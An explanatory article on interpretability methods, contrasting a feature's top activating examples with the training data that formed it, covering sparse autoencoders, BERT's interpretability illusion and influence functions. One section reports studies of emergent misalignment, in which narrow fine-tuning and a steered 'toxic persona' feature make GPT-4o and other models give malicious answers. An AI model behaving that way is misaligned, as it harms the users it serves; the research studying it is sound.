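# What activates a feature and what training data produced it

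## What activates a feature and what made it form

Interpretability research studies what goes on inside neural networks, the programs behind today's language models and image classifiers. A network passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers. The output depends on the input and on the network's weights, a large set of adjustable values. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the network's errors on a collection of examples, the training data.

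Researchers often find quantities in those lists of numbers that track some recognisable property of the input, such as dog fur in a photograph or mathematical notation in a text. These quantities are called features, and a feature's value on a given input is its activation. A high activation means the feature responds strongly to that input.

The usual way to explain a feature is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. If they are all in French, it is probably a French feature. These inputs mostly don't show how the feature formed, though it is easy to assume they do. Formation is the part of the learning process in which a feature comes to exist and to respond as it does. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, observes that most interpretability research treats the trained model as static, even though a learning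 process produced it.

### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

The simplest feature is a single neuron, one entry in a layer's list of numbers. Neurons are convenient because anyone can read their values directly, but they often don't correspond to a single property. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on image classifiers, shows a neuron that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. The article also describes the activations of all $d$ neurons in a layer as a point in a $d$-dimensional activation space. Each neuron is an axis of that space, and any other direction, which is a mixture of neurons, is also a candidate feature.

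A common hypothesis is that a layer's activation vector is a weighted sum of such directions. In the notation of the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of interpretability papers and notes, features with directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$ and strengths $x_1, x_2, \dots$ add up to $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$. If there are more features than neurons, the directions can't all be at right angles to one another, and finding them becomes a separate problem.

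Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a widely used tool for this. An SAE is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. In the form that *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) gives, it takes an activation vector $a$ and computes

$$z = g(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder, on the left, produces a vector $z$ that is much longer than $a$. The function $g$ sets either all negative entries (ReLU) or all but the few largest (TopK) to zero. The decoder, on the right, uses the remaining entries to compute $\hat a$, a reconstruction of $a$. Training pushes $\hat a$ towards $a$ while keeping $z$ sparse (mostly zeros). Each entry $z_k$ is the activation of one SAE feature, and column $k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction.

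An SAE feature may not match a quantity the model uses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, points out that if two true features always occur together in the activations, reconstruction cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions.

Pythia-70M is a small language model with about 70 million weights, trained on a public text corpus called the Pile. It belongs to a family that the research group EleutherAI released with checkpoints saved during training. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) presents two SAE features of this model, numbers 9500 and 31939, and associates the first with LaTeX, a markup language used to typeset mathematical formulas. The model's internal vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) has 512 entries, so a feature numbered 31939 means that an SAE dictionary for this model can be at least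 sixty times as long as the vector it decomposes.

### How researchers find the top examples

To make a list of examples for feature 9500, a researcher runs every text in a collection, called the scanned dataset, through Pythia-70M. At each token the SAE turns the model's activation vector into $z$, and the researcher records $z_{9500}$. A text of 200 tokens yields 200 numbers, so the researcher needs a rule to reduce them to one score. The maximum is a natural choice. A sum is also possible, though *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) warns, for image networks, that negative activations then cancel positive ones. The researcher sorts the texts by score, keeps the top ones as the feature's maximally activating examples, and highlights the tokens where the activation was high.

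*Circuit Insights* (2025) describes two slightly different ways to prepare the examples used to describe a feature. The descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features, seem to be based on a handful of top texts, with each token's activation rescaled to a range such as 0 to 10. Earlier work suggested that using more than five or ten texts adds little. MaxAct* stores the 1,000 highest activations and draws 15 inputs from them at random, so its examples all rank high but may not include the highest.

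Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of teaching notes, traces the underlying idea to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan and writes it as a maximisation. With $f(x;\theta)$ for the activation on input $x$ of a network with weights $\theta$, the aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x} f(x;\theta).$$

Only $x$ varies. The weights $\theta$ stay exactly as training left them, and no term in the formula refers to the training data.

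### Two questions about one feature

The maximisation answers what one might call the activation question: in the finished model, on which inputs is the feature's activation high?

The question of what made a feature form is counterfactual: which training examples, had they been absent, would have left the feature missing, weaker or later to appear? Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make much the same distinction for model behaviour in general. They argue that asking why a model did something on a particular input is useful, for instance to companies that want to assure product quality, but that asking why the model developed the behaviour at all is more scientific.

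Write $\theta(D)$ for the weights that result from training on a dataset $D$, and $m(\theta)$ for some measure of the feature, such as its average activation on a fixed set of LaTeX texts. For a set $S$ of training examples, the formation question concerns the difference

$$m(\theta(D)) - m(\theta(D \setminus S)).$$

The direct way to find it is counterfactual retraining, which means training the model again with $S$ removed (or, in a variant, with extra examples added) and measuring what differs. The change may only delay a feature, so one has to measure during training as well as at the end. When $S$ is a single example, the procedure is called leave-one-out. Its main limitation, as Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, is that it requires a new training run for every example.

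The size of $S$ matters a lot. If ten thousand documents all teach a model LaTeX, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, while deleting all of them might remove the feature. Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, found something similar with images. They trained small classifiers on a tenth of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and scored the training images by their importance for the concept "snake" in a hidden layer. Then they deleted the 10,000 highest-scoring images and retrained. The concept was as easy to detect as before, although the training set had contained only about 2,190 snake pictures, less than a quarter of the number deleted.

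This result is striking, but it shows only that the retrained networks still separated snakes from other things at that layer. To detect the concept, Konz and colleagues fitted a new linear classifier to each retrained network, using the original snake pictures, whether or not they had been deleted from the training data. They did not run the harder test of whether a particular neuron would survive the same deletion and retraining.

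Feature 9500 is also hard to track across retraining, because its number is a position in one dictionary. If someone retrained Pythia-70M and fitted a new SAE to it, the new LaTeX feature, if there was one, could be anywhere in the new dictionary, and they would have to find it before comparing anything. The SAE also has its own training data, which could matter as much as the model's.

The phrase "had they been absent" is also ambiguous. Order matters because examples that come later in training have more influence on the final model. Biderman and colleagues distinguish methods based on hypothetically reshuffling the data and retraining from methods that hold the actual run fixed and estimate each example's effect on that specific model. They complain that published work often conflates the two, which can give different results.

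### Why neither list contains the other

Suppose we had two lists for feature 9500, one of the texts that activate it most and one of the training examples without which it would have been weaker. The lists would probably overlap, since LaTeX documents could plausibly appear in both, but each would also include texts missing from the other.

A mathematics paper from 2026 can activate the feature as strongly as any text in the Pile, but it cannot have helped to form the feature, because the Pile dates from 2020. The same is true of inputs that nobody would write. The synthetic images in *Feature Visualization* start as random noise, which an optimisation procedure adjusts until a chosen neuron responds strongly. None of them were in the network's training data. Similarly, Chen and colleagues use random blocks of tokens, repeated, to measure induction heads, which are components of a language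 model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. An induction head responds strongly to such a sequence, even though the sequence almost certainly appears nowhere in the training data.

Conversely, texts can help form a feature without activating it, as a toy model shows. Let a feature be $f = \max(0,\, p + q - 1)$, where $p$ comes from an earlier layer and detects backslashes, and $q$ detects mathematical vocabulary. On a LaTeX document both are 1, so $f = 1$. On a list of Windows file paths, $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so $f = 0$, and file paths will never appear among the feature's top examples. Yet file paths may be a large part of what trained the earlier layer to detect backslashes. Without them in the training data, $p$ might reach only 0.4 on the LaTeX document, which would lower $f$ there from 1 to 0.4.

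Real models have the same structure. An induction head typically depends on a previous-token head, a component in an earlier layer that attends to the token just before the current one, so a text that strengthens the previous-token head can help the induction head indirectly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, but their scores count only an example's effect through the unit's own weights. They exclude indirect effects because, they argue, adding up the influence along whole paths would introduce a lot of noise.

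If the scanned dataset is the training data itself, every text on the list could have helped form the feature. But the list still doesn't show whether the feature would have been any weaker without a particular text.

### Three things people mean by "cause"

Part of the trouble is that researchers use the word "cause" for three different relations.

To test whether a part of the input affects a feature's activation, one can alter that part and leave the model unchanged. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* tested whether people could judge which of two square patches, laid over different parts of an image, would change a unit's activation more. People were right 60% of the time with no help, 68% after seeing synthetic images that activate the unit strongly, and 66 to 67% after seeing alternatives such as real images from a dataset. For feature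 9500, one could remove the dollar signs and backslashes from a text and measure how much the activation drops.

Another is between the feature and the model's output. Ablation tests this by setting the feature to zero while the model runs. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) give the example of a neuron that robustly and uniquely detects dogs, whose removal should make the network worse at classifying dogs. Similarly, if feature 9500 matters to Pythia-70M's output, removing it should make the model worse at continuing a formula. A feature can have a clear trigger and still fail this test.

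Testing how training data affected a feature's formation requires changing the data and training the model again. Patching images or zeroing neurons in the finished model cannot replace this test.

The literature's vocabulary is confusing because "cause" and "feature" mean different things in different papers. *Feature Visualization* recommends synthetic inputs because they separate what causes a behaviour from what merely correlates with the causes, and the causes in question are properties of the input. Chen and colleagues use the "causal origins" of a unit to mean training data. Zhang and colleagues sort methods into feature attribution, component attribution and data attribution, which correspond roughly to the three relations, except that a "feature" in their scheme is a part of the input, like a pixel or a token.

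### Which gradients reach the training data

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use gradients instead. A gradient is a list of the rates at which one number changes as each of several others changes slightly. The choice of those other numbers matters a great deal.

The gradient of a feature's activation with respect to the input, $\nabla_x f$, shows which small changes to the input would raise the activation. (For text, $x$ stands for the vectors that represent the tokens, since a word can't be changed slightly.) This gradient is also used to produce synthetic images from noise. The gradient of the model's output with respect to the activation estimates the feature's effect on the output. Räuker and colleagues caution that this estimate is only as accurate as its straight-line approximation. Both calculations hold the weights fixed, and neither includes a training example.

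Training data affects a model by changing its weights. In plain gradient descent, a training step on an example $z$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(z;\theta)$, where $L$ is the model's error on $z$ and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta f$ shows which weight changes would raise the feature's activation. Comparing the two gives an estimate of whether $z$ pushed the feature up or down. This comparison is the starting point for influence functions, which estimate how a measured quantity would change if one training example counted slightly more. Gradients with respect to inputs or activations can't be compared with the weight change in this way. Methods using any of these gradients go by names like "gradient-based attribution", so it helps to check what the gradient is taken with respect to.

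Chen and colleagues selected the published examples for feature 9500 by using weight gradients to estimate each training sample's influence on the feature. The top-ranked samples contain LaTeX-like expressions and symbols. They look like a list of maximally activating examples, but activation did not determine the ranking. The ranking is also not a counterfactual result. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that influence scores "do not inherently imply causality", so they retrained models to check their scores for attention heads. They report no retraining for feature 9500 and describe its samples as a preliminary, qualitative check.

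## What the most strongly activating examples show and what they do not

If the top examples for a feature are all LaTeX documents, this shows only that LaTeX documents activated it most strongly among the texts scanned. The broader description, "this feature responds to LaTeX", is a hypothesis about inputs that nobody has run yet. It's easy to test by running the model on new LaTeX documents and some other documents and comparing the feature's activations.

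### How well people can predict activations from examples

In the late 2010s, many researchers explained image classifiers with synthetic images like those in *Feature Visualization*. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such images help people predict what a network will respond to. On each trial, participants saw reference images that produced very high and very low activations in one feature map, a detector that the network applies at every position in an image. They then chose which of two new photographs strongly activated the feature map.

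The ten participants in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also about 3.7 seconds faster on average with photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had included only as a baseline. In a second experiment, with a single strongly activating image as the reference, accuracy dropped to 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs.

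A few top examples can be a good basis for prediction. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, which developers hold back from training, so they played no part in forming the detectors they helped explain.

Borowski and colleagues wanted to find the best performance people could reach, so they made the task easier by drawing the two new photographs from opposite extremes of activation. Nobody had to judge an image with a moderate activation. People did much worse in the patch-covering test described earlier, even with example images to help them. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but it seems easier to recognise the kind of image that activates a unit than to know what in the image the unit responds to.

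### One BERT neuron with several explanations

A top list can only contain inputs from the scanned dataset, and this can matter a lot. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this while trying to explain neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the standard model, without fine-tuning. For each sentence, they took the 768-entry final-layer vector of the special token that BERT places at the start, and treated each entry as a neuron. Then they looked at the sentences with the highest values.

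Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning in every dataset for which they published its top sentences, but the meaning kept changing.

| Dataset | Sentences | Top sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs | 164,246 | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| QNLI (passages from Wikipedia) | 58,645 | Historical events, each starting with a date |
| Toronto BookCorpus (online novels) | 198,085 | Characters taking an object out of a pocket or bag |
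| Random subset of English Wikipedia | 203,736 | No examples published |

A researcher with only the Quora list would probably have called this a song neuron and moved on.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people whether sets of ten sentences contained a pattern, meaning any property that several of the sentences shared. Each set was either the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the 768-dimensional space, or ten sentences picked at random. Two people judged each set, knowing which dataset it came from but not whether it was a top ten or a random pick.

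Both people found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets of top ten sentences for neurons, neither did in 3, and they disagreed about 2. In the 29 sets of sentences picked at random, both found a pattern in only 4, neither did in 14, and they disagreed about 11. So they weren't just imagining the patterns in the top tens. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

This is a loose measure of agreement because it counts two annotators as agreeing if both found some pattern, even if they found different ones, and it doesn't correct for agreement by chance. The annotators also varied widely. One recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions. The samples are small, with five to eight sets of neuron sentences per dataset.

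I think the result for random directions is the most worrying one for anyone who treats a coherent list of examples as proof of a real feature.

 Both people found a pattern in 27 of the 33 sets for random directions and disagreed about the other 6. Nobody had any reason to think the network used those directions for anything. (SAEs fitted to untrained models can also produce features with coherent top examples.)

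Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the themes of random directions to the geometry of BERT's vectors. Sentences from the four datasets lie in different regions of the space, and a simple linear classifier can tell the datasets apart with high accuracy. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close to each other and tend to share a topic. Another dataset lies in a different region, so its ten furthest sentences share a different topic.

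To check this, they measured the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the distances among the top sentences and the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours. It averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for directions without one. The difference is statistically clear, but both values are low, so it's hard to say how much of the illusion this explains. Unusual sentences were also common in the lists. The most distant 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in 56 of them. The illusion persisted without these outliers.

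Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish several ways in which BERT might represent a concept:

- A *global* concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences with the concept.
- A *dataset-level* concept also has a direction, but the direction is only meaningful in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
- A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction at all.

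They looked for the first two by counting words. For each neuron, they sorted a dataset's sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a given token became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron–token pairs. It happened for 23 to 30% of pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets. A pair would almost never pass in all four by chance, so BERT does seem to have some global directions, but it seems to have many more that hold only within one dataset. Ten top sentences are a poor way to tell which kind a direction is.

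The researchers recommend scanning several datasets. They tested neurons and random directions, not SAE features, which might be less prone to the problem because SAEs are designed to separate mixed concepts. But an SAE feature's list of top examples is also limited to the texts that were scanned.

BERT was trained on English Wikipedia and BookCorpus, a collection of novels, so Quora questions cannot have shaped neuron 221. Passages from Wikipedia and BookCorpus could have shaped it, but the two sources produced different lists of the most strongly activating examples.

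### What the top of the range can hide

Even with the right dataset, the top few examples are a tiny and unusual part of the data. In *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024) set up a test case where they knew what the top examples should show.

They trained a small network to classify white shapes on a black background as squares, ovals or hearts. In the training images, shape and position were correlated: squares tended to be on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. In the version they examined most closely, this rule held for about 60% of the images. The network could therefore use position as a shortcut, and separate evidence suggested that it did to some extent. When they sorted test images by position, images in similar positions had somewhat similar internal representations,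 a pattern absent in a network not trained on the biased data.

They then ranked images by the activation of the output neuron for "square". The top six were all large squares, with no preference for the left. Next they took six images from around the point where the activation changes sign, where the network is least sure. Three were other shapes on the left, one was a square on the left, and two were squares elsewhere. This is what one would expect if being on the left adds to the "square" score, so that a heart on the left scores too high and a square on the right scores too low.

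Six images from each range is not much evidence, though O'Mahony and colleagues report the same pattern at other strengths of the bias. They also knew what to look for, and someone who didn't might have seen only a muddle of shapes in the middle range. The neuron was an output neuron, whose activation can be negative. Most SAE features have activations that are zero or positive, so for them one would have to sample from several bands of positive activation instead.

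Still, the example is useful because O'Mahony and colleagues put the correlation into the training data themselves, so they knew one influence on the neuron, and the top examples did not show it.

### High activation and effect on the output

A feature whose top examples are all about France may have little effect on what the model writes. This matters because people often want to use a feature once they have explained it, for example by boosting this one to make the model talk about France or setting it to zero to stop the model from doing so.

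*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) shows why with a small example. Suppose two internal quantities always have the same value on natural text, so the activations are $H = (X, X)$, and the output is $F(H) = H_2$. The first quantity predicts the output perfectly, with a regression slope of 1, but changing it alone does nothing because the output depends only on the second. The two quantities would also have identical lists of top examples, so reading the lists would not reveal which one affects the output.

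Their general result follows the same logic. Natural prompts move the activations in only some directions. If an intervention pushes the activations in a direction that the prompts never did, we can't tell from data on activations and outputs alone how the output will change, or even whether it will go up or down.

With access to the model, one can compute a gradient. Guo and colleagues write $\Delta(H)$ for the change that an intervention makes to the activations and estimate its average effect as

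$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top}\nabla F(H)\big].$$

Here $\nabla F(H)$ is the rate at which the output, the log-probability of the right answer, changes with each activation. They compared this with the prediction of a linear probe that regresses the output on the feature's score at the last token of the prompt. The prediction is the probe's slope times the average change in that score.

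They tested the gradient and the probe on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model and tasks such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and simple addition. For each chosen feature, they set its activation to zero and recorded whether the right answer became more or less likely. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction in 91 to 97% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 17 to 35% for the probe.

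The second figure is low partly because the probe used only the last token, where many features were never active. Zeroing those features changes nothing at that position, so the probe predicted an effect of exactly zero, which Guo and colleagues counted as a miss. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the probe did worse than a coin flip. Probes that used averages over all positions fixed most of this problem, but they still overestimated effects overall.

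The gradient's estimate matched the effect of very small changes almost exactly, as the definition of a gradient roughly guarantees. But when Guo and colleagues added a feature's direction at five times its highest observed activation, the result differed from the estimate by more than half for most features.

One of their examples is easy to picture. Gemma-2-9B continues "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Zeroing the feature that a statistical discovery method ranked first for the task barely changed this. Zeroing the one it ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. (Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results.)

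In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that a feature's activation was a much less precise guide to its effect on the model's answers than activation times the gradient of the output. Their experiments concern statistical scores more than lists of texts. They took reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B Instruct answered correctly and ranked the SAE features on each question. Zeroing the top ten by average activation left 92% of the answers exactly right, while zeroing the top ten by activation times gradient left only 51%. Activation was still somewhat informative, since zeroing the more active half of the active features left 53% of the answers exactly right and zeroing the less active half left 98%.

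Both studies take gradients with respect to activations, so their scores indicate what a feature does in the finished model better than its activation does, but are no better at indicating which training data formed it.

### From activation to origin: the toxic persona feature

An explanation based on top examples can easily turn into a claim about training, as an OpenAI study of emergent misalignment shows. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the features behind this in GPT-4o.

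They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model, which has been pretrained on general text but not yet trained as an assistant. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on various sets of bad advice and measured which features became more active on 44 test prompts. They numbered the features by the size of the increase and tried steering with each of the top 1,000 by adding a multiple of its direction to the model's activations. Feature 10 controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

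On web text, the examples that most strongly activated feature 10 were mostly quotations from morally questionable characters. One was a conversation in which German airmen from the Second World War joke about shelling mansions. On a public collection of chats, the top examples were jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to break its rules, and passages that users had flagged as offensive. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature.

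They then tested this description on 15,000 new jailbreak prompts and 15,000 new ordinary instructions, and had another model pick out the jailbreaks that ask the assistant to play an unrestrained character. A random prompt of this kind activates feature 10 more strongly than a random ordinary instruction about 96% of the time, and more strongly than a random jailbreak of another kind 93% of the time. So there is good evidence about what activates the feature and, from the steering experiments, about its effect on the output.

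Their claim about training is more tentative. They write that the model "may learn a variety of personas, including misaligned ones" during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers then amplifies them. The two parts of this claim need different evidence.

The claim that the feature existed before fine-tuning is well supported, since the SAE learned its features from the base model. Wang and colleagues also found that adding feature 10 to the original model lowers its error on the bad-advice data, which helps to explain why fine-tuning would strengthen it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly extracts a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, and describes this as the difference between "a pre-existing cause and a post-hoc descriptor". "Cause" here means a cause of the misaligned behaviour.

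The top examples don't test the other idea, that the feature came from particular pretraining texts, such as quotations from villains. These examples may not even come from the pretraining data. According to a footnote, the texts used for interpretation came from an open-source dataset, different from the pretraining data used to train the SAE. But an appendix describes the same examples as documents from "our pretraining dataset".

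One could test this guess by pretraining one model without texts of this kind and another without an equal amount of unrelated text, then looking for the corresponding feature in each to see whether it is weaker or missing only in the first. This would be extremely expensive for GPT-4o, but a smaller model with a similar feature might be enough.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated where such features come from in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They studied 23 features that caused misalignment when used for steering, drawn from four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). The models' training data is not public, so they instead ranked one million web documents from an open corpus by average activation. The top documents included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion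 pieces.

Each model was then fine-tuned on the top 1,000 documents for one of its features, and that feature's activation rose in 21 of 23 cases. This is evidence that such text can strengthen an existing feature, but it does not show that the text created the feature.

The documents did not reliably produce misalignment. For three features, Vetter and colleagues turned documents into question-and-answer pairs while keeping the original content. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.58%, from a model that was incoherent in 32% of its answers. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new pairs inspired by the same documents, the rate reached 10.42% with less than 10% incoherence, compared with 3.96% for pairs inspired by random documents. Both the content and the form of the pairs therefore mattered. These results don't settle whether the documents helped form the features in pretraining, because a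 document could have done so and still fail to make a finished assistant misbehave.

Vetter and colleagues write that their method "does not establish that these documents causally contributed to learning those features". They say the direct test would be to filter out or add such documents during pretraining or a later training stage, but they couldn't afford to run it.

### If the scanned dataset is the training corpus

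One could argue that the problem in both persona studies comes from the choice of corpus, and that a list of top activating examples drawn from the actual training data would at least contain candidate causes.

Finding the texts that most strongly activate a feature takes only one pass of the model over the corpus, with no gradients and no retraining. These texts are a sensible starting point for an experimenter who wants to remove data. Under some conditions, ranking texts by activation approximates ranking them by gradient-based influence.

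But it is probably better to remove a whole category of texts, such as all LaTeX documents, than the individual texts on the list. Konz and colleagues' snake experiment suggests that deleting fifteen LaTeX documents from the Pile is unlikely to do much to a LaTeX feature. Someone has to guess the category from the examples, though, and for neuron 221, Wikipedia and the novels suggested different categories.

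The list can also leave out important candidates, such as the Windows file paths in the earlier toy model. The ranking uses the finished model's activations, so a text that mattered early in training, when the feature still responded to something else, might no longer activate it.

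## Using influence functions to score training examples by their effect on a feature

A list of top examples can't include texts that helped to form a feature without activating it, such as the Windows file paths in the toy model. Influence functions can find such texts, at least in principle, because they are based on how each training example changes the model's weights. The technique comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017.

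### Deriving the score

Suppose a model has $N$ training examples, and write $L(z,\theta)$ for its loss, or error, on example $z$ when its weights are $\theta$. The aim of training is to find the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L(z_i,\theta).$$

An example is either in the training set or not, and one can't take the derivative of a yes-or-no choice. So we let one example $z$ count slightly more than the others, by an amount $\varepsilon$ that can vary continuously:

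$$\theta^*(\varepsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)+\varepsilon L(z,\theta).$$

Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives the original training problem, $\varepsilon=1/N$ adds a second copy of $z$, and $\varepsilon=-1/N$ deletes $z$.

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla J(\theta^*(\varepsilon))+\varepsilon\nabla L(z,\theta^*(\varepsilon))=0$. Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon=0$, gives

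$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of $J$, the matrix of its second derivatives. It describes how the gradient of the training loss changes with each weight.

We now know how the weights shift, but we want to know how the feature shifts. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the last step for any measurable quantity that depends on the weights. Let $f(P)$ be the feature's average activation on a fixed set of inputs $P$, called the probe set. By the chain rule,

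$$\text{score}(z)=-\nabla f(P)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z).$$

With this sign, a positive score means that $z$ strengthens the feature on $P$. Deleting $z$ should lower $f(P)$ by about $\text{score}(z)/N$, so $\text{score}(z)/N$ estimates the formation difference $m(\theta(D))-m(\theta(D\setminus S))$ when $S$ contains only $z$.

Papers use different sign conventions. Most take $f$ to be the model's loss on some test text, so a helpful example lowers $f$. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) therefore drops the minus sign so that a positive score still means the example helps.

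The role of $H^{-1}$ is easiest to see with a single weight. If the average loss is $\tfrac12 h(\theta-\theta^*)^2$ and the extra example has gradient $g$, the minimum moves by about $-\varepsilon g/h$. The same example therefore moves the minimum a long way when $h$ is small but hardly at all when $h$ is large, because even a small move would then noticeably worsen the fit to the other examples.

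The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum, that training reached it and that the Hessian $H$ has an inverse. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets these conditions, but neural networks generally don't. Their loss has many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching any of them. $H$ can then have directions with zero or negative curvature, where the formula doesn't apply.

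The usual fix is to replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton Hessian $G$, a related matrix whose curvature is never negative, and to add a positive number $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. The inverse is then $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Damping amounts to a penalty for moving away from the current weights. If $\lambda$ is very large, the curvature hardly matters, and the result is nearly the same as ranking by the dot product of the two gradients.

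### EK-FAC in plain words

For Pythia-70M, the Hessian would have about $5\times10^{15}$ entries, which is too many for anyone to invert it. Koh and Liang used an iterative method that never builds the matrix, but it can take thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. Grosse and colleagues instead used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) and applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

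EK-FAC builds on a simpler method, K-FAC, which ignores interactions between weights in different layers. Within a layer, the gradient for a weight is the activation that enters through that weight multiplied by the gradient at the output it feeds. K-FAC treats these two numbers as statistically independent, so it only needs to measure how the layer's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together.

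A layer with 512 inputs and 2,048 outputs has about a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 1.1 trillion entries. The two smaller matrices together have about 4.5 million.

These matrices determine a set of directions in the space of the layer's weights and an estimate of how sharply the loss curves along each one. The "E" in EK-FAC refers to a correction of this estimate, which keeps the directions but remeasures the curvature along each one using the training data. To apply the inverse to a gradient, one splits the gradient into components along these directions and divides each component by its curvature plus $\lambda$.

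EK-FAC's correction may not matter much. Sindlinger and colleagues found a correlation of at least 0.97 between the two methods' rankings on a small language model, and EK-FAC needed an extra pass over the data.

Researchers also save work by computing $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f(P)$ once for each feature and then taking its dot product with the gradient of every training example. They still need a gradient for each example, so they often score only a sample of the training data.

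### From a saliency score to a feature

The derivation does not require $f$ to be a loss. In *Pair the Dots*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2020) applied influence functions to a quantity much closer to a model's internals. They studied text classifiers, including some that label film reviews as positive or negative. For each word in a review, they calculated a saliency score, which measures how sensitive the predicted label is to that word's vector. This score is a gradient that depends on the model's weights, so they could differentiate it again with respect to the weights and apply the formula above.

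For the review "i loved it!", "loved" was the most salient word, and the training reviews that most influenced its saliency mostly contained "love" or "loved". The method also helped explain errors. One model misclassified a review advising people to lower their expectations of a film because it focused on the word "best" in "the best way". Meng and colleagues traced this to training reviews that use "best" as praise, such as "another best of the year selection". These explanations are plausible, but plausible examples are weak evidence, as the top sentences for random directions in BERT showed.

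Replacing the saliency score with a feature's activation gives the combined procedure. For feature 9500 of Pythia-70M, it would go like this:

1. Choose the feature and keep its SAE fixed, so that the number 9500 always refers to the same direction and the same encoder.
2. Choose a probe set $P$, for example 50 LaTeX texts on which the feature is strongly active.
3. Compute the average activation on $P$ and its gradient with respect to the weights of Pythia-70M.
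4. Compute the gradient of the ordinary training loss on each candidate text from the Pile, and score the text with the formula.
5. Train again without the highest-scoring texts, and separately without the same number of randomly chosen texts, and compare the feature in the resulting models.

Chen and colleagues published a general version of this procedure and carried out the last step for attention heads.

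The gradient in the third step covers only the layers up to the point where the SAE reads the activations. Later layers don't affect the feature, so their weights contribute nothing to a layer-by-layer score. Some researchers leave out more weights. Grosse and colleagues, for instance, left out the attention weights and used only those of the multilayer perceptrons, the parts of a transformer layer that process each token separately.

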